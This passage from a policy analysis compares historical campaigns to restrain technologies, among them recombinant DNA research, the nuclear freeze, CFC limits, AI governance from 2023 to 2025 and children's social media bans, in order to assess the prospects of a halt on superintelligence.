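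It also mattered who would lose. Europe's freeze fell heavily on American farmers and seed companies, and Australia's law fell on mostly American platforms. Neither group had many voters where the decisions were made. By that standard, a British halt should be easier to pass than an American one but would achieve less, because most of the companies it would affect are based in the United States.

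Germany is the exception, because it closed its own nuclear power stations and German companies and customers bore the cost. That makes it the best precedent for an American halt, but the closures took 30 years of organised opposition to achieve.

### How often does a change of opinion lead to a limit?

The four cases above don't show how often a fast change of opinion leads to limits on a technology, because all four ended in laws. The same four cases would exist whether opinion had turned against a technology five times in the past century or 400 times. To estimate the rate, someone would have to list the shifts in opinion first, without knowing how they ended, and then count how many led to laws.

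Two of the cases allow a rough version of that count, because many countries faced the same event or idea at once. Around 30 countries had nuclear power when the Fukushima accident happened, and most of them kept it. Perrino found in October 2026 that more than 60 countries were formally exploring age restrictions on social media, but only seven, less than 12 percent, had put a ban into force. Many of the others started recently and may still do so.

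Several countries have since moved to limit children's use of social media. Greece passed a ban for under-15s on 22 October, with only the governing party voting in favour, according to TechRadar's *Greece passes under-15 social media ban*. The ban takes effect in January 2027. Andorra set a minimum age of 16 in November with the support of all but one parliamentary group (Biometric Update's *Andorra sets 16 years as minimum age* (2026)). Britain plans to keep under-16s off social media from spring 2027, and Denmark has drafted a bill that would take effect that July.

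These countries watch each other, so they are not independent tests. Australia took the risk of going first, and each government that followed could point to the ones before it, just as legislators signing a statement can point to earlier signatories. If that pattern held for a halt, the first country to pass one might matter far more than its share of the AI industry would suggest. But followers can also learn from a bad example, and by the time most of them were deciding, they knew how many Australian children still had accounts.

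Some countries have delayed, blocked or rejected social media bans for children. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to carry out its identity checks. France passed a ban for under-15s, but its Constitutional Council struck it down in August on free expression grounds. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or opposed a full ban, and Canada has proposed a law that would require platforms to design safer services for children instead of excluding them.

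## When has such a moment passed without lasting law, or come back later?

In early 1977, most people who followed genetic engineering expected Congress to regulate it and were mainly arguing about how strict the law should be (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977), but no law passed. A few years later, the American campaign to freeze nuclear weapons won millions of votes but also produced no law. Concern about the ozone layer died down in the early 1980s, then came back and led to a treaty that every country has since joined. The first wave of political concern about AI began in 2023 and had mostly ended by early 2025, a year and a half before the bills to ban superintelligence.

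### Genetic engineering and the law that never came

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, producing what they call recombinant DNA. They usually grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some feared that a modified strain could escape and start an epidemic. In July 1974 a group of American scientists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until they could assess the risk. Berg and Singer recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that everyone complied.

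In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume the work under strict rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories, and researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, warned against regulating risks that nobody could measure, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The scientists thought they had calmed the public, but Time's *Doomsday* reports that the meeting led to frightening headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later.

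The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned the Asilomar rules into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines applied only to scientists with NIH funding. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily, according to a briefing for Congress by Johnson (1982), *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

By then the dispute had spread to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, enjoyed fighting with Harvard and had once proposed paving over its main courtyard for parking, as Scheffler recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025). On 7 July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on certain experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The council later extended the moratorium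 by four months.

A board of local residents used the time to hear 75 hours of testimony and decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council made almost all of its recommendations law in February 1977, and even Vellucci voted for them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. This moratorium ended because the people who imposed it got an answer they trusted. It also had a drawback that opponents of a one-sided halt would recognise, as members of one Harvard laboratory told Chira for *Red Tape and DNA* that scientists in California had made a discovery their own laboratory could have pursued.

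### What stopped the DNA bills

Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time. Some would have stopped all the research pending a risk assessment, while others would have licensed laboratories. Kennedy wanted an 11-member commission that would issue licences and send out inspectors. Six of its members had to be people who had never worked in biological research.

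The evidence changed while Congress was working on these bills. In June 1977 about 50 scientists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss K12, the weak strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. They agreed unanimously that adding DNA to it could not turn it into an epidemic germ. Tests on human volunteers also suggested that it could not establish itself outside a laboratory. That summer, Sullivan noted in the newspaper article *Legislating the Laboratories* that the bills were advancing just as some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm were changing their minds. Fredrickson later admitted that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines should have consulted experts on infection, who knew better how unlikely an epidemic was.

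Scientists also lobbied hard against the bills. At two research conferences, 277 of them signed protests. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that more than two dozen scientific groups agreed on a common set of principles. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Some opponents compared the bills to Stalin's suppression of Soviet genetics. Sullivan doubted the comparison because Congress wanted to decide what was safe, whereas Stalin's officials had decided what was true.

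Most of the lobbyists would have accepted some kind of law. Harvard wanted a federal law that would override stricter local rules like those in Cambridge, while Kennedy wanted to let communities set their own. So people who agreed that Congress should act couldn't agree on what the law should say. According to Xconomy, the House committee chairman also disliked the chairman of the subcommittee drafting the bill. One bill in each chamber got through committee, but neither reached the floor.

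The existing guidelines made it easy to give up on legislation. They already covered most of the research, and the NIH could stop funding anyone who ignored them. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* points out that they were also easier to revise than a law. Kennedy put off action on his bill in September 1977. When the NIH relaxed its rules at the end of 1978, the health secretary asked regulators to use their existing powers to apply those rules to companies. In 1981 the NIH exempted experiments with K12, which about 80 percent of studies used.

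The new evidence, the lobbying and the NIH guidelines all worked against the bills in the same few months, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The scientists wanted to continue their research, which gave them a reason to play down the danger. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Chira that the NIH was weakening its rules without scientific criteria. But some of those who changed their minds had given up their own experiments in 1974, and later experience supports them. Berg and Singer count millions of experiments over 20 years without documented harm to public health.

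Opponents of a halt can therefore cite this case as a warning about alarmed experts. Supporters can reply that the scientists stopped first and looked for evidence during the pause. The scientists could also test the worst fear fairly easily, by checking whether a weak germ survived in volunteers. Nobody has an equally easy test of whether people could control a superintelligence.

The alarm led to local laws, though Congress passed none. Scheffler counted 90 communities around Boston that had their own rules on recombinant DNA by 2024. The area has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler argues that the rules helped the industry, because a company that followed them knew its neighbours were less likely to shut it down.

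### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze was a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, launched the American campaign for it. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the campaign won over nearly all peace groups, along with mainstream churches, professional bodies and unions.

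On 12 June 1982, supporters of a nuclear freeze rallied in Central Park in New York. Nukewatch puts the crowd at one million, and Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* at 750,000. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in nine states and the District of Columbia, and lost only in Arizona. Nukewatch reports that about 18 million Americans voted on it and 60 percent were in favour.

But the freeze doesn't seem to have raised turnout. Ranney (1983) found an average turnout of 37.6 percent on the freeze questions, compared with 40.2 percent for all referendums that year. A politician could reasonably conclude that most voters liked the idea and few would punish anyone over it.

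Support in the House grew quickly. In June 1982 the Foreign Affairs Committee backed a nuclear freeze, with seven Republicans voting for it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. In August the full House voted by a two-vote margin to replace the freeze with a milder text, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590*. After the November election the House passed the freeze easily, but the Senate set it aside.

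| Date | Who voted | For a freeze | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1982 | House Foreign Affairs Committee | 26 | 9 |
| 5 August 1982 | House | 202 | 204 |
| 4 May 1983 | House | 278 | 149 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate | 40 | 58 |

The resolution the House passed was not binding. It set goals for negotiators in talks with the Soviet Union, according to Voteview. Just before the vote, President Reagan's supporters added a clause that would cancel any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Illinois Issues (1983) concluded that the final text neither endorsed Reagan's policy nor completely rejected it. Members could vote for it and still tell constituents that they supported the president.

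On 24 May, within three weeks of the freeze vote, the House backed the recommendations of the Scowcroft Commission, which had proposed deploying 100 new MX missiles, and Reagan thanked members of both parties (Reagan Library, 1983). Since 278 members had voted for the freeze, dozens must have voted for both. Campaigners for a halt to superintelligence could meet the same problem if the House passed a resolution on AI and then funded the data centres.

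Several things weakened the campaign after that. The White House had set up a special group in 1982 to counter its influence on public opinion, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles, which gave worried people a different hope. The campaign had also tied itself to the Democrats, who put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost 49 states. Reagan, meanwhile, had started to talk much more warmly about peace.

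### Did the freeze campaign change arms control anyway?

Many supporters of the nuclear freeze campaign think it helped bring about later arms agreements. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) credits the campaign with making Reagan reverse his refusal to negotiate with the Soviet Union, which led to several agreements in quick succession. The two countries agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles and in 1991 to cut their long-range weapons.

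Some good evidence supports the claim. Reagan first suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, but he later told the protesters, "I'm with you." In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to see the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Harrison quotes both remarks in *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) and estimates that protest raised the chance of Reagan's change of approach by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of the treaties by only 5 to 15 points.

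Harrison is probably right to separate the two. Reagan's government began talks on medium-range missiles in November 1981, before the largest American protests. The treaties came years after the campaign had faded, and they probably depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. But Reagan wanted to look peaceful before an election, which gave him a good reason to change his tone, and the change made later talks easier.

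In December 1982 Congress also withheld funds for building the MX missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway, in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (1983), call this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history and credit the freeze movement for it. The House reversed its position six months later.

### The ozone layer, where the window opened twice

Manufacturers once used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light would mean more skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, so the warning rested on laboratory chemistry and calculation.

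The United States acted on it anyway. Environmental groups publicised the danger, many people stopped buying sprays, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in nearly all of them. Companies could switch to pumps or cheaper gases, so the ban cost consumers very little.

Then progress stopped. No substitute was as cheap as CFCs for refrigerators, foam and cleaning electronic parts, and growing sales for these uses made up for the lost sales in sprays. When American officials proposed a limit on total production in 1980, manufacturers formed an alliance to oppose it, and the Reagan administration dropped the proposal. The threat also came to seem smaller. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate was 2 to 4 percent. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes because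 it saw little prospect of selling them.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that about a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. Newspapers soon had satellite pictures of an "ozone hole". The hole hurt nobody directly, and scientists were not yet certain what caused it, but people could now see the kind of damage the theory had predicted.

Governments already had a convention to build on, which they had signed in Vienna two months before the discovery. It set no limits but committed them to keep working on the problem. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to stop production altogether.

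DuPont's change of position made this much easier. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Harrison explains that a global limit would create that market, and DuPont was well placed to supply it. Nobody would pay more for a new refrigerant without a limit, and few governments would accept a limit unless a substitute was likely.

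Campaigners helped in some places. Harrison describes a Friends of the Earth boycott that led the British aerosol industry to support regulation before the stricter 1990 deal, but estimates protest's effect on that deal at only 1 to 10 percentage points. The United States also stood to gain even if it acted alone. Harrison cites benefits of about $3.5 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer, against costs of $21 billion.

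Supporters of a halt can take some encouragement from this case, because the limits came before scientists had proved the cause of the ozone hole, and because the issue came back stronger after stalling. The industry's change of position would be hard to repeat. A company that stopped making CFCs could sell a replacement to the same customers, but Harrison sees no obvious substitute for the most advanced AI models. Narrower tools might replace some of their uses, but an AI company would have to believe these could earn as much as a superintelligence.

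### AI from 2023 to early 2025

The pause letter of March 2023 got AI into the news, but no major company paused. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most powerful models. Two weeks later he and the heads of other AI companies signed the one-sentence warning about extinction that ControlAI later showed to British legislators.

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer then held a series of private forums to teach senators about AI. The first, in September, brought in Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the heads of Google and Nvidia, along with union leaders and academics. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* reports that some senators complained that they could not ask questions themselves and that the press could not attend.

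Superintelligence got little attention at the forums. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, tried to raise it at the second forum in October, but another speaker recommended leaving it out. The Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* reports that he thought superintelligence could arrive within three years. He wanted a new agency and a rule requiring companies to prove their products safe. In May 2024 Schumer's group published a plan that mostly recommended more spending on AI research and left lawmaking to the committees.

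Governments did more than legislators. On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also founded the testing body that is now the AI Security Institute. None of this required a legislative vote, so it happened quickly, but a later government could also undo it quickly.

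California came closest to a strong law. SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Developers could also have been sued if they failed to take reasonable care and a disaster followed. Both chambers passed the bill, but several large AI companies and some prominent Democrats opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost, regardless of whether anyone used them for something risky.

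Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones, which made rivalry with China a more urgent subject. At a summit in Paris three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, which contained much less about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley declaration.

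The change of president explains the revocation but not the lack of laws, since Congress had passed nothing in the 18 months before the election and Newsom is a Democrat. A better explanation is that nothing alarming had happened. Famous people had warned legislators about AI, but the AI that voters used was chatbots that wrote emails and made things up. In the ozone case, too, a warning without visible damage was enough for a cheap measure but not an expensive one.

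The DNA bills failed because researchers had shown the danger to be small, but when these proposals failed, the size of the danger was still an open question. New evidence could therefore revive the issue, as the break-ins of July 2026 did. Britain also still had its testing body, and campaigners had used the quiet period to brief legislators.

### How often have societies held a technology back?

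In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet internet and firearms, which Japan banned for 250 years. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases but says many need much more work.

Maas thinks we underestimate how common restraint is, because abandoned projects get less attention than new weapons. People also tend to assume afterwards that a project failed because it could never have worked. They can be wrong about that, but it is also easy to mistake an ordinary failure for restraint. Maas's list includes early electric cars, which he says lost to petrol cars partly because drivers saw petrol engines as more masculine. Batteries of the time were also heavy and soon ran flat. If that was the main reason, electric cars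 lost because they were a worse product, and their failure isn't evidence of restraint.

Nuclear weapons are one of the few cases where we can calculate how often national programmes ended without a lasting result. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so between 22 and 29 of those programmes, or more than 70 percent, ended without a lasting arsenal. That is a surprisingly good record for a weapon with obvious military value, but for superintelligence, even one country going ahead might be too many.

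Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in December 2022 that societies regularly slow down valuable technologies, including nuclear power, human cloning and many kinds of medical research, often without anyone calling it restraint. Her examples are good evidence that people do not always build whatever is profitable. They are weaker evidence about a race between rival states, because a country that delays a vaccine does not usually fear that an enemy will use it first.

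Harrison asked the narrower question of whether protest makes restraint more likely, and measured its effect as

P(restraint with protest) − P(restraint without protest).

If a limit had an 80 percent chance of happening with protests and a 60 percent chance without them, protest gets credit for 20 percentage points. One version of *Efficacy of AI Activism* instead subtracted the chance without protests from 100 percent, which would give 40 points in this example. A reader objected that this treats the limit as certain once people protest.

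| Limit | Harrison's estimate of protest's effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| European freeze on modified crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| German exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Early national bans on CFCs | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Stricter ozone treaty of 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison says these are one person's judgements, made after two to four hours of reading on each case, and discloses having taken part in AI protests. The cases leave out protests that failed completely.

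Maas himself doubts that AI will be easy to restrain. Governments found it easier to drop a technology that took years to develop, earned nothing along the way and belonged to a single institution. AI earns money at every stage, and several companies in at least two rival countries are building it. Public aversion to a technology also helped in the past. In 2022, Maas thought there was little public aversion to AI, but polls suggest this has changed.

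### The nine cases side by side

No single feature in the table below decided the outcome. Europe froze approvals of genetically modified crops although they had not made anyone ill, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear tests in the middle of the Cold War. The clearest pattern is that where a limit lasted, people or governments usually had a substitute that gave them most of what they wanted, even if it cost more. Supporters of the nuclear freeze, by contrast, asked both superpowers to give up new weapons and offered each only the other's promise in return.

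Nine cases are too few to prove this, and several entries are matters of judgement. "Producers" means those who would have had to stop or change what they were doing.

| Case | Visible victims | Substitutes | Producers | Rivalry between states | Checking compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide and drug testing, 1962 | Thousands of children | Drugs that passed the tests | Many companies | Little | Fairly easy | Lasting law on testing |
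| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, 1963 | Islanders and a fishing crew | Underground tests | Four governments | Intense | Easy | Lasting treaty, though two states stayed out |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–78 | None | Weaker bacteria | Many laboratories, mostly with NIH money | Some, over industry | Fairly easy through funding | No federal law; guidelines that the NIH later relaxed |
| Ozone layer, 1974–87 | None at first, then a visible hole | Cheap for sprays, later for other uses | A few large chemical companies | Some, over trade | Fairly easy | Ban on sprays, a stall, then a lasting treaty |
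| Nuclear freeze, 1982–83 | None since 1945, apart from testing | None | Two governments | Intense | Disputed | Non-binding House resolution |
| Modified crops in Europe, 1998–2004 | None | Ordinary crops | A few large companies | Some, over trade | Fairly easy | Freeze of five and a half years; national bans continued |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | People in Japan who had to leave their homes | Other power stations, at a cost | Four power companies | Little | Easy | Lasting law |
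| AI, 2023 to early 2025 | None from loss of control | Narrower AI, for some uses | A handful of companies | Intense | Hard | Voluntary promises and an order that Trump revoked |
| Social media for children in Australia, 2024 | Some families blamed it for children's deaths | Messaging and other services | About ten platforms | Little | Hard | Law in force, with many children evading it |
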